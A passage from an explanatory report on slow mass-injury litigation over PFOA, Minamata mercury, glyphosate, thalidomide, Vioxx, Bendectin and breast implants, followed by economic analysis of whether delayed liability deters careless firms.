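2. An independent company spent a year interviewing about 69,000 people and taking their blood, as the C8 Science Panel recounts. DuPont's money paid for the survey, and most adults received $400 for taking part.
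3. From late 2006 the panel ran a series of studies. It estimated the past blood levels of 28,541 residents from the plant's emissions, wind patterns, river and groundwater flow, and each person's address history.
4. For each disease, the panel decided whether there was a "probable link", which the settlement defined as a connection more likely than not among the residents.

Residents had been exposed to enough PFOA for health effects to show. Their blood contained an average of 83 micrograms per litre, compared with 2 to 5 for Americans in general, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *C8 Health Project Summary*.

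The panel published its findings between December 2011 and October 2012. It found probable links between PFOA and kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol, according to *Science Panel Reports and Findings*, a page by Hill Peterson, one of the residents' law firms. It found no probable link with stroke, asthma, lupus, type 1 diabetes, multiple sclerosis and several other diseases, according to Claims Journal (2012). DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause the diseases the panel linked to it. In return, the residents gave up the right to sue over any disease the panel did not link.

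So the panel decided once, for everyone, which diseases the chemical could cause. Each patient still had to prove that it had caused their own illness, and about 3,500 of them sued. The judge began with bellwether trials, test cases whose results help both sides value similar claims. Carla Bartlett, who had kidney cancer, won $1.6 million in 2015. DuPont lost two more trials, and in 2017 it and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million, an average of $189,000 each. Travis Abbott, a later claimant who had had testicular cancer twice, won $40 million in 2020 and kept it on appeal.

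Asking scientists first worked well here, mainly because the contamination was heavy and local and DuPont was rich enough to pay for the research. But it took seven years, and patients could not sue for their illnesses in the meantime. It also fixed the answers as of 2012, so later research cannot change them. Boston, Keck and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Roux, argue in *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* that newer studies call the links to kidney cancer and thyroid disease into question. But in 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. If the panel was wrong to link PFOA to thyroid disease, DuPont has overpaid, and residents with any disease the panel missed cannot sue for it.

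Public water companies sued over the cost of filtering PFAS out of their supplies, so they did not need to prove that the chemicals had made anyone ill. Laboratories can measure PFAS in water. In 2023 3M agreed to pay the water companies at least $10.3 billion. DuPont and its successor companies agreed to pay another $1.2 billion.

### Minamata: the same delay under another legal system

The long American delays described so far all arose under common law, which may have contributed to them. The Minamata case arose in Japan, where the law is based on a civil code. A factory owned by the chemical company Chisso began releasing mercury into the bay at Minamata in 1932. On 1 May 1956, Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, reported an epidemic of an unknown nervous disease, mostly among fishing families. By 1959, researchers at Kumamoto University had traced the disease to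 organic mercury in the fish.

Hosokawa fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease. The company stopped his experiments and kept the result secret. That December it offered the patients small payments under a contract that ruled out further claims even if the factory turned out to be the cause. The government did not name the factory's mercury as the cause until September 1968, four months after Chisso stopped using the process.

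Families sued in June 1969. In March 1973 the court in Kumamoto found Chisso negligent, declared the 1959 contract void and awarded most victims between 16 and 18 million yen. Chisso did not appeal. Clarence Borel also sued in 1969 and his widow won in 1973, so the Japanese and American lawsuits took about the same time. Thirteen of Minamata's seventeen years passed before anyone sued, because of concealment, poverty and the standing of a large employer. Quebec, whose private law also comes from a civil code, took even longer over tobacco. Two examples are too few to show which kind of system is faster on average, but they show that long delays also happen outside common law.

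Japanese judges also shifted the burden of proof. Mercury from another company poisoned people along a river in Niigata, where doctors recognised the disease in 1965. Patients sued in 1967 and won in 1971. The court held that once the patients had traced the mercury to the factory gate, the company had to prove that it was not the source.

Later, it became hard to tell which people with mild symptoms had been poisoned. Severe mercury poisoning is easy to recognise, but numb hands and feet can also come from diabetes or old age. Under rules from 1977, officials generally required a combination of symptoms, and they have certified only about 3,000 people. In 2013 Japan's Supreme Court accepted that numbness alone could be enough. Governments have also paid smaller sums to tens of thousands of uncertified people, under a political settlement of 1995 and a law of 2009. In September 2023 a court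 in Osaka found that all 128 claimants had the disease, but six months later a court in Kumamoto rejected all 144 claims in a similar case. Both cases went to appeal, nearly seventy years after Hosokawa's report.

### Glyphosate: the patients won, then federal law stopped them

Monsanto began selling the weedkiller Roundup in 1974, with glyphosate as its active ingredient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long held that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, apart from a few years of doubt after a study in the 1980s found kidney tumours in mice. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". The disagreement arises partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the regulators assess whether it is likely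 to at the doses people receive.

Patients with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, began suing that year. In 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, $250 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for his losses. The trial judge cut the total to about $78 million. In 2020 an appeal court upheld the verdict but cut the total again, to about $20 million. Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, stopped fighting the case and paid.

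Johnson could not have won on statistics alone. When Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled the human studies in 2019, they found a 41% higher rate of lymphoma among the most heavily exposed people. That implies a 29% probability that exposure caused such a person's lymphoma, and civil courts require more than 50%. Claimants relied on doctors who testified that they had ruled out the patient's other known causes. This is weak evidence for a disease whose cause is usually unknown, because the unknown causes remain possible. A dozen juries found for patients and others found for Bayer. By July 2026 Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

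Most of the winning claims depended on the argument that the label should have carried a cancer warning. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about twenty years, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury on that ground. Monsanto argued that federal law preempted his claim, as it had preempted smokers' claims about advertising.

Preemption is easy to apply when a company cannot obey both federal and state rules, but harder when state law requires more of the same thing. The federal pesticide law lets states restrict pesticides more than the EPA does, but it forbids any state labelling requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Lower courts had disagreed about whether that blocked lawsuits like Durnell's. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) lists two federal appeal courts and the state courts of California and Oregon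 among those that had let them proceed.

On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Monsanto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a jury award for a missing warning is a state labelling requirement. The state requirement differed from the federal one because the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning, and a maker must use the approved label. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined in dissent by Neil Gorsuch, thought the federal requirement was the law's general ban on misleading labels. In her view, Missouri law required the same thing, and the EPA could have been wrong about this label. She pointed out that the agency had once fined Monsanto over a label it had approved, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports.

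Durnell had also argued that lawsuits are needed because regulators are slow to respond to new evidence. According to Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the majority was not persuaded because makers must report new safety information, the EPA can monitor products, and citizens can petition the agency. It is unclear whether these safeguards are good enough, but after the ruling a patient cannot ask a jury to decide that question for pesticide labels. Hjelmaas expects companies to use the decision under other federal labelling laws with similar wording. Michael Herz, the law professor who wrote the Regulatory Review's article, thinks the decision depended on one clause and should not apply widely. Both could be right, since several other statutes contain nearly the same clause.

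The ruling still allowed other claims, such as defective design and fraud, but in October 2026 a Missouri jury rejected those too, in the first verdict since the ruling. On 20 November a St Louis judge approved a class settlement of up to $7.25 billion, which objectors may still appeal. It covers current patients and people who fall ill in later years after using Roundup before February 2026. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that a farm worker with long exposure and an aggressive lymphoma before the age of 60 would receive $165,000 on average, and someone diagnosed at 78 or older $10,000.

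Heavy exposure and early illness also make it more likely that the weedkiller was the cause, so the negotiated schedule works a little like proportional liability. In 2020, Bayer proposed something closer to the West Virginia model, a class settlement with an expert science panel. A federal judge doubted that anyone could bind future patients to a panel's verdict while the science was still changing, and Bayer withdrew the plan. One lawyer objected to the 2026 version for a similar reason, because it commits people who are not yet ill while the product stays on sale to farmers. Bayer has removed glyphosate from its new lawn and garden versions of the weedkiller, though no American regulator told it to.

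### The dates

| Date | Agent Orange | PFOA (West Virginia) | Minamata disease | Glyphosate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1940s as a farm weedkiller ingredient; 1965 in Vietnam | 1951, first use at the plant | 1932, first release of mercury | 1974 |
| First credible warning | 1969 | 1961, inside DuPont | 1956 | 1985, in mice; 2015, cancer agency |
| Scientific consensus | 1994, for three cancers | 2012, the panel's findings; some still disputed | 1959 among researchers; 1968 for the government | None |
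| First suit | 1978 | 1999 (*Tennant*) | 1967 in Niigata; 1969 in Minamata | 2015 |
| First lasting win | None | 2022 (*Abbott*) | 1971 in Niigata; 1973 in Minamata | 2020 (*Johnson*) |
| General settlement | 1984 | 2017 | 1973, for certified patients | 2020; class settlement 2026 |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | 1970, military stops using it | 2015, end of the US phase-out; 2024, drinking-water limit | 1968, Chisso stops the process | No US ban; Bayer drops it from new lawn products from 2023 |
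| Legal lag | No win after 57 years, but a settlement after 15 | 61 years; 10 from consensus | 17 years in Minamata; 14 from the researchers' consensus | 35 years from the first warning, or 5 from 2015; no consensus to count from |

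## When did courts act quickly, and were they right?

Mass injury claims do not always take decades. Bayer paid Dewayne Johnson five years after the cancer agency classified glyphosate, but scientists still disagree about whether juries like his were right. The disputes over thalidomide, Vioxx, Bendectin and silicone breast implants also took years rather than generations, and they are easier to judge because researchers have since established most of the facts. The claimants were right about the sedative thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx. On present evidence, they were wrong about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin and about most of the illnesses they blamed on implants.

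### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 and advertised it as "harmless as a sugar cookie", according to DW's *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on* (2021). Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015) reports that the drug harms an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, but one pill in that period could be enough to injure it. Many of the affected babies had hands that grew almost directly from their shoulders.

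Most doctors would never see the limb deformity caused by thalidomide in their careers, so a few cases in one hospital were alarming. Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia separately traced it to the drug in 1961. On 26 November a German newspaper reported the suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. More than 10,000 children had been born with defects. Americans mostly escaped because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, refused to approve the drug. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults and about the drug's use in pregnancy.

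Lawsuits played no part in ending the sales. In Britain, where the drinks company Distillers had sold the drug through a subsidiary, parents began suing in 1962. The cause was hardly in doubt by then, but English law required them to prove negligence, and no English court had settled whether a drug maker owed a duty to a child not yet born. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979) describes what followed. In 1968 Distillers settled 65 claims for 40% of what each family would have received if its claim had fully succeeded, on condition that the families withdrew the allegation of negligence. Most other families had missed the three-year time limit and needed a judge's permission to sue late. By 1971 another 389 claims were waiting.

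In 1972 Distillers, which had made £64.8 million before tax the previous year, offered those families £3.25 million over ten years. *The Sunday Times* attacked the offer, and a court barred the paper from publishing a further article on how the disaster had happened, because it might prejudice the pending claims. Other newspapers, members of Parliament and many of the company's shareholders took up the families' cause, and by January 1973 the offer had reached £20 million. A judge approved the settlement that July, though Distillers never admitted negligence.

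German families did not get a ruling either. A criminal trial of senior Grünenthal staff ran from 1968 to 1970 and ended without a verdict. Grünenthal paid 100 million marks into a foundation, and the victims lost the right to sue the company.

Doctors identified thalidomide as the cause about two years after birth deformities began to rise in 1959, but British families waited another twelve years for a general settlement. Knowing the cause did not quickly settle who was at fault, and public anger seems to have raised the payment more than any legal argument did.

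### Vioxx

Merck, an American drug company, began selling Vioxx in 1999, mainly for arthritis. In March 2000 it finished a trial that randomly assigned patients to Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which cleared its drug. The label carried no warning about the result until April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the data.

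Another Merck trial provided the missing comparison with a placebo, which half the patients took. It tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. The FDA said it had not required this.

Sales ended because of the maker's own data, and partly by luck, since the trial was about bowels. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* points out that the ordinary system, in which doctors report suspected side effects, is bad at detecting when a drug causes a common illness. A doctor whose 65-year-old arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the painkiller. The same paper suggests that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and other serious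 events worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the trial's excess risk to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for much less time than the trial patients.

Lawyers filed a growing number of reports of the drug's side effects between the publication of the naproxen trial and the 2002 warning, according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*. Merck continued to sell the drug and withdrew it only later.

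The first Vioxx injury trial ended in August 2005 with a $253 million verdict in Texas. State limits on damages cut it to about $26 million, and an appeal court later overturned it. Merck fought 18 trials, won most of them, and agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle. *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* (Parloff, 2007) explains that the risk seemed to last only while a patient was taking the drug, so nobody would fall ill from it twenty years later. Merck waited three years, until by its own count the time limit for suing had passed in 42 states. It then knew roughly how many claims it would ever face, which an asbestos company could not have known in 1973.

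The settlement also avoided arguments over what had caused each heart attack. The clinical trial that ended Vioxx sales implied a relative risk of about 1.9, or a 48% probability that the drug had caused a given user's illness, and civil courts normally require more than 50%. Claimants instead had to pass three "gates", which the VIOXX Claims Administrator (2009) describes. They needed hospital records of a heart attack or the right type of stroke, and pharmacy or doctors' records showing that the patient had received at least 30 pills, with enough of them close to the event. More than 51,000 people enrolled. California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits* put the cost at about nine months of Merck's profit. Analysts had expected as much as $25 billion.

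### Why these two were quick

Five features seem to have helped, though neither case had all of them.

| Feature | Thalidomide | Vioxx | A slow case without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay before the harm appears | Yes, under nine months | Yes, while taking the drug | Asbestos, about 40 years for mesothelioma |
| Distinctive injury | Yes | No, heart attacks are common | PFOA, whose illnesses all have other causes |
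| One maker | Yes, in each country | Yes | Lead paint, with many pigment makers |
| Controlled data | No, only doctors' case reports at first | Yes, randomised trials | Tobacco, since nobody can assign people to smoke for decades |
| Records of exposure | Patchy | Yes, pharmacy records | Agent Orange, where few veterans knew their dose |

A harm that appears quickly, a distinctive disease or a single source is not enough alone to make courts act quickly. An opioid overdose kills within hours, but the general settlement took 21 years. DES caused a very distinctive cancer, but until 1980 nearly all the daughters whose cases were decided lost because they could not name the maker. The poisoning at Minamata came from one factory, but its owner hid what it knew.

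An unusual injury and clinical trials can also substitute for each other as evidence that a product caused harm. The injury from thalidomide was so unusual that no clinical trial was needed to identify the cause. Vioxx caused a more common kind of injury, but Merck had run trials that could show the link. If a product causes an ordinary illness and nobody has run a controlled study, neither kind of evidence is available. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, but the slow cases fit it fairly well.

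### Bendectin

Richardson-Merrell, the company that tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, had sold Bendectin since 1956. Some 33 million women took it during pregnancy. About three babies in a hundred have a serious birth defect whatever their mothers take, so roughly a million of these women would have had an affected child even if the drug was harmless. Some of those children had missing fingers or limbs, which after thalidomide looked like proof that Bendectin had caused the defects.

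The first family sued over Bendectin in 1977. McBride, who was known for his work on thalidomide, testified for claimants. An Australian tribunal later struck him off the medical register for falsifying data in related animal experiments. The company stopped making Bendectin in 1983, when insurance was costing nearly as much as the drug brought in. The FDA had not asked it to stop. In 1985 a jury hearing more than 800 claims together found for the company. A few other juries awarded damages, in one case $95 million, but judges overturned all of the awards.

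When thalidomide left the market, the deformities stopped. When Bendectin left, the rate of birth defects stayed the same.

### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons began using silicone implants in the early 1960s, when no law required makers to show that such devices were safe. In 1982 doctors reported that a few patients with implants had developed connective tissue diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body. In 1984 a San Francisco jury ordered Dow Corning, the largest maker, to pay Maria Stern about $1.7 million. Another jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million in 1991, and an appeals court upheld the award in 1994.

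The FDA restricted silicone breast implants in 1992, saying the makers had not shown they were safe, and tens of thousands of lawsuits followed. In 1994 the makers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement. More than 400,000 women registered, far more than the fund could pay, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

The first large controlled study appeared only in 1994 and found no link with these diseases. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reviewed the research and reached the same conclusion. It also found that implants often ruptured or hardened and that many women needed further surgery. Researchers have since linked some implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma, and they still dispute whether implants cause fatigue and other general symptoms. So the juries were wrong about the main charge, although the implants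 did harm some women in other ways.

The jurors had some excuse for their verdict, because they saw company papers in which Dow Corning's staff worried about leaking gel, and they learned that the company had done little research on long-term effects. The company was wrong to leave those studies undone for thirty years, but their absence could not show that silicone had made Hopkins ill.

### Screening the experts

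Lawsuits over Bendectin also changed how American judges treat scientific evidence. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two boys with limb defects whose mothers had taken the drug, sued its maker in California. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The boys' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical resemblance to known causes of birth defects, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The lower courts excluded the boys' evidence under a 1923 rule that allowed evidence from a method only if scientists in the field generally accepted it.

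In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that rule. A federal judge must instead check that expert evidence rests on valid science and bears on the case. The judge may ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and how widely scientists accept it. The new test was looser in principle, and the boys had won. But when the case went back, the appeal court excluded their experts again, partly because none of them could show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

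Screening expert witnesses protects makers from verdicts like those over implants. If the judge excludes the experts on general causation, thousands of claims can end at once, before any jury hears them. This happened in 2023, when a federal judge in New York excluded the experts of families who blamed autism on paracetamol taken in pregnancy. The families appealed.

The *Daubert* test for expert evidence also delays sound claims, mainly when the harm is moderate and nobody has studied it. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a judge who had excluded the experts of an electrician with lung cancer after finding each study they cited too weak. Several weak studies together may persuade a scientist even if none would alone. A claimant who loses this way usually cannot sue again when better studies appear. A maker may also now benefit from never having studied its product. Dow Corning's lack of research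 hurt it before a jury in 1984, but under *Daubert* that lack could have kept the claim from reaching a jury.

Thalidomide claims would probably have survived the screening with a short delay. At the end of 1961 the evidence consisted of two doctors' case reports, nobody knew how the drug did its damage, and mice, the usual test animals, were less sensitive to it than people. But other animal tests confirmed the effect by April 1962. The West Virginia residents who sued over PFOA would have struggled much more without the studies that DuPont agreed to pay for.

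### What false alarms cost

After Bendectin, the only drug with FDA approval for morning sickness, left the market, American women had no approved replacement until the same combination of ingredients returned in 2013. It is uncertain how much they lost, because some researchers now doubt that the drug works much better than a placebo. The wider loss may be the medicines that companies never tested or sold for pregnant women, but nobody can count those.

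Dow Corning spent nine years in bankruptcy and emerged with a $3.2 billion plan, much of it for claims about diseases that implants probably did not cause. Some chemical firms feared similar suits and stopped supplying material for other implants, such as heart valves and brain shunts, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers. Many women spent years afraid of an illness they were no more likely to get than anyone else.

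The European Environment Agency reports that the four regulatory false alarms in its survey had mainly economic costs, although the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 also led to some deaths. That count covered only government action, so it could not include Bendectin, which lawsuits drove off the market. Lawsuits also helped bring about the restrictions on implants, while doctors' reports and clinical trial data ended sales of the two drugs that did cause the alleged harm. These four well-known cases cannot show that this is the usual pattern.

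Some of the delay in the slow cases is therefore needed to avoid punishing makers of harmless products. How long to wait for evidence depends on the decision. Suppose a drug, if it is dangerous, causes $500 million of injury a year, and withdrawing it would cost patients $50 million a year in lost relief. Withdrawal makes sense once the chance that the drug is dangerous passes 10%. A civil court requires a chance above 50% before it makes anyone pay. That is fair to the maker, but waiting for that much evidence takes far too long when deciding whether to keep selling the drug. A maker or regulator can act on the weaker evidence without declaring anyone at fault.

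Waiting makes rulings more accurate only while evidence is still coming in. Seven years of research on PFOA separated the diseases it probably caused from those it probably did not. The 43 years between the British study of asbestosis and the ruling for Borel's widow added very little accuracy, because specialists already knew that asbestos dust harmed workers.

### The dates

| Date | Thalidomide | Vioxx | Silicone implants (systemic disease) | Bendectin |
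|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1957 in Germany; 1958 in Britain | 1999 | Early 1960s | 1956 |
| First credible warning | 1960, nerve damage; 1961, birth defects | 2000 | 1982, case reports that later research did not support | 1969, case reports that later research did not support |
| Scientific consensus | 1962 | 2004 | 1999, no link | 1980s, no link |
| First suit | 1962 | 2001 | Early 1980s | 1977 |
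| First lasting win | None in Britain or Germany | 2008 (*McDarby*, in New Jersey) | 1994 (*Hopkins*) | None |
| General settlement | 1970 in Germany; 1973 in Britain | 2007 | 1994, but it collapsed; Dow Corning's plan 2004 | None |
| Main regulatory act or withdrawal | 1961, makers withdraw it | 2004, Merck withdraws it | 1992, US restrictions, lifted in 2006 | 1983, maker withdraws it |
| Legal lag | No win; 12 years from the birth-defect warning to the British settlement | 8 years; 4 from consensus | 12 years, for a claim the science later rejected | No win, rightly |

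## Does a distant lawsuit make firms careful today?

The dates in the earlier tables show when claimants collected money. A firm that expects a lawsuit can change its conduct long before then. The maker of Bendectin stopped selling the drug because of the cost of insurance, although no claimant ever won a lasting judgment. Merck withdrew Vioxx eleven months before the first injury verdict. So the 75 years between Lucy Deane's report and the judgment for Borel's widow do not by themselves prove that the law left insulation workers unprotected. If the makers had expected in 1935 to pay in 1973, and had cared, they could have tested the dust and printed warnings in 1935.

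Since the 1980s, economists have worked out when the threat of a distant lawsuit should make a firm careful, and a few have measured what firms do when that threat grows.

### Lawsuits or rules

The standard theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the next year, asked why societies leave some dangers to the courts and regulate others. His answer depends on four questions:

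- Who knows more about the danger, the firm or a public authority? Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which helps if the firm understands its own plant best.
- Could the firm pay for all the harm it might do? If not, it has little reason to worry about the part it could never pay.
- Would anyone sue? A firm that expects to get away with the harm has no financial reason to prevent it.
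- What does each system cost to run? Regulators have to supervise everybody, while courts act only after someone is hurt. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that it costs a dollar or more to deliver each dollar that a victim receives.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents, such as a fall from a defective ladder. Shavell thinks regulation should directly limit many hazards to health and the environment, largely because victims often fail to sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he explains that such harm may be hard to trace or may be spread over many people. If a factory's smoke does $50 of damage a year to each of 100,000 households, the total is $5 million, but no household will hire a lawyer over $50. Dewees, in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation* (1992), adds that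 illnesses may appear years after the discharge and that any proof of causation is usually statistical. He also thinks regulators have better information about these harms, because one agency can study a pollutant once, while separate claimants would have to prove the same facts in court again and again.

Shavell's model puts the problem in symbols. A firm spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. An accident does harm *h*. The firm has assets *y*, and the chance that anyone sues is *q*. The best level of care for everyone together makes this sum as small as possible:

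x + p(x) · h

A firm that faces only liability makes a different sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

In the last term, the firm pays the cost of the harm or everything it owns, whichever is less, and only if someone sues. It therefore takes only as much care as it would for a smaller harm. A regulator avoids this problem by ordering the precaution directly, but it does not know each firm's *h*, so it has to set one standard to fit the average firm.

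Suppose three chemical plants each have a 10% chance of an accident, which a $3 million safety system would remove. An accident would do $20 million of harm at the plant in open country, $50 million at the one near a village and $200 million at the one near a city. The expected harm is $2 million, $5 million and $20 million, so the system is worth installing near the village and the city but not in open country. If every owner could pay in full and was certain to be sued, the owners would install it at those two plants, and the total cost would be $8 million, including the $2 million of expected harm in open country.

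Now suppose each owner has only $40 million and a 50% chance of being sued. The owner in open country expects to pay $1 million and the other two expect to pay $2 million each, so nobody fits a $3 million system, and the expected harm is $27 million. A rule that all three must fit it costs $9 million, which wastes a little money in open country but is far better than relying on lawsuits.

Liability would do better than regulation if the owners were richer and more likely to be sued, or if the plants differed more and the regulator could not tell them apart. Shavell's main conclusion is that it is usually best to use both. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of a suit leads the more dangerous firms to exceed that standard. This does not work if the firms are so poor, or so unlikely to be sued, that liability adds nothing.

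### A payment twenty years away

Shavell's firm pays as soon as it does the harm, which the makers of asbestos and cigarettes did not. To see what the delay does, suppose a firm causes $100 million of harm. If anyone sues, it will pay that sum in 20 years, and the chance of a suit is 30%. The firm can earn 7% a year on its money, so it needs only $25.8 million now to have $100 million in 20 years:

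$100 million ÷ 1.07²⁰ = $25.8 million

$25.8 million × 0.30 = $7.75 million

The firm expects to bear about $7.75 million, valued at the time of the harm, so it would refuse to spend $10 million on a precaution certain to prevent all of the harm. Changing one assumption at a time shows why the firm doesn't expect to bear the other $92 million.

| What the firm expects | Cost to it, valued at the time of the harm |
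|---|---|
| Certain suit, immediate payment | $100 million |
| 30% chance of suit, immediate payment | $30 million |
| Certain suit, payment after 20 years | $25.8 million |
| 30% chance of suit, payment after 20 years | $7.75 million |
| The same, with 7% annual interest on the award | $30 million |
| The same, with interest, but the firm has only $150 million when the award comes | $11.6 million |

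It is tempting to blame latency, but latency alone does not cause the shortfall. Suppose workers breathe a dust today and fall ill in 20 years, and the firm pays them on the day they fall ill. The payment is far off and so costs the firm less today, but the illness is equally far off, and anyone who discounts future costs would discount both. (Some people object to counting a future illness for less than a present one. If they are right, a firm that discounts will take too little care over latent harm even when it pays promptly.)

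Part of the shortfall comes from late payment, with the delay measured from the illness rather than the exposure. Interest on the award would remove that part if the court set the rate at what the firm could earn. To correct for the chance that a firm escapes suit, Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the probability of being held liable, which here would mean an award of about $333 million. But both corrections make the award larger, and 20 years of interest alone would raise the original $100 million to $387 million, which many firms could not pay.

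Managers' short horizons also reduce the incentive to be careful. Katzman (1987), in *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, points out that because of staff turnover, a person who reduces a remote risk may never be rewarded for it. If one manager in ten leaves each year, the person deciding today has only a 12% chance of still being in the job in 20 years. But Katzman also mentions early experiments in which corporate risk managers did pay attention to rare disasters.

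Latency makes all of this worse by giving firms and witnesses time to disappear.

DuPont's pollution with PFOA is the best-documented case in which causing harm seems to have been profitable for a company despite the damages it later paid. An earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* used company papers disclosed in trials to argue that emitting the chemical was the best choice for shareholders, even if DuPont foresaw the damages, mostly because of the lag between the decision to emit and the payment. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) ask why regulation and concern for the company's reputation also failed, so that the emissions lasted six decades. This is only one company, and researchers chose it because the outcome was so bad. But DuPont was rich, employed its own toxicologists and eventually paid, so it should have been one of the easier firms to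 deter.

### Firms with too little to lose

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay a judgment in full. For example, a small haulage company with $2 million in assets that carries toxic waste would lose no more from a $50 million spill than from a $2 million one. Shavell notes that large firms can also be judgment-proof if the harm they could do is large enough.

A rich firm can also make itself judgment-proof by moving its dangerous work into a company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that long-delayed harm encourages this because the damages are large and the firm has decades to move its assets out of reach. Using a regression analysis of small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, they link the stricter liability rules of the early 1970s to a substantial change in the rate at which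 small firms entered risky sectors. They conclude that such divestiture may be a serious problem.

The timing fits, since *Borel* dates from 1973. But the United States also introduced national workplace and pollution rules in those years, and small firms may have entered risky industries partly because inspectors were less likely to visit them. A study of entry rates can't show that a particular large firm set up or hired a small one to avoid paying.

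*The Limits of Limited Liability*, a working paper by Akey and Appel (2018), offers a cleaner test. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Federal appeal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Others required proof that it had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to defraud creditors. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) the Supreme Court rejected the broader standards and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or run the site itself.

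The ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little in the rest, where the courts already applied the narrow test. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas using the Environmental Protection Agency's records for 1994 to 2003. They found that:

- Plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by nearly 10%, relative to the comparison plants, in the five years after the ruling.
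- They became 12% to 25% less likely to take steps such as installing better process controls.
- Their output did not change measurably, so the extra pollution came from taking less care and not from producing more.
- The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries in poor financial health, which are the ones most likely to leave a bill for the parent.
- Plants without a parent company showed no effect, which makes a regional boom or slump an unlikely explanation.

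Shares in the most affected parent companies also rose by about 1.5% around the Supreme Court hearing, so investors seem to have recognized the protection's value.

This is good evidence that firms respond to bills they may not receive for years. It also means that the threat of liability was keeping some plants cleaner before 1998. But the threat came from a federal agency that had a list of sites and could order clean-ups, so polluters were much more likely to be pursued than firms that fear only lawsuits from sick neighbours.

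### How managers respond to a new cancer risk

A manager who hears that a chemical in the factory causes cancer knows that claims may arrive in twenty years. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied how firms respond to this risk. They used a federal survey of 4,490 workplaces to find industries where workers had been exposed to any of 121 substances that the US government added to its official list of carcinogens after 1981. They then compared 2,209 affected firms between 1980 and 2006 with 8,373 similar firms whose workers had no such exposure.

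Within a few years the affected firms had grown to be about 10% larger than the others, and at least half of that growth came from buying other businesses. They tended to buy companies with strong cash flow in unrelated industries. Among affected firms already close to bankruptcy, assets grew by 38% more than at similar unaffected firms, and sales by 48% more. Affected firms in good financial health did not grow.

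Gormley and Matsa think the managers were largely protecting themselves. Affected firms paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher, and their shares did worse when the deals were announced. Chief executives who expanded their firms a lot were less likely to lose their jobs later. Firms where outside investors had more control paid out more money to shareholders instead of expanding.

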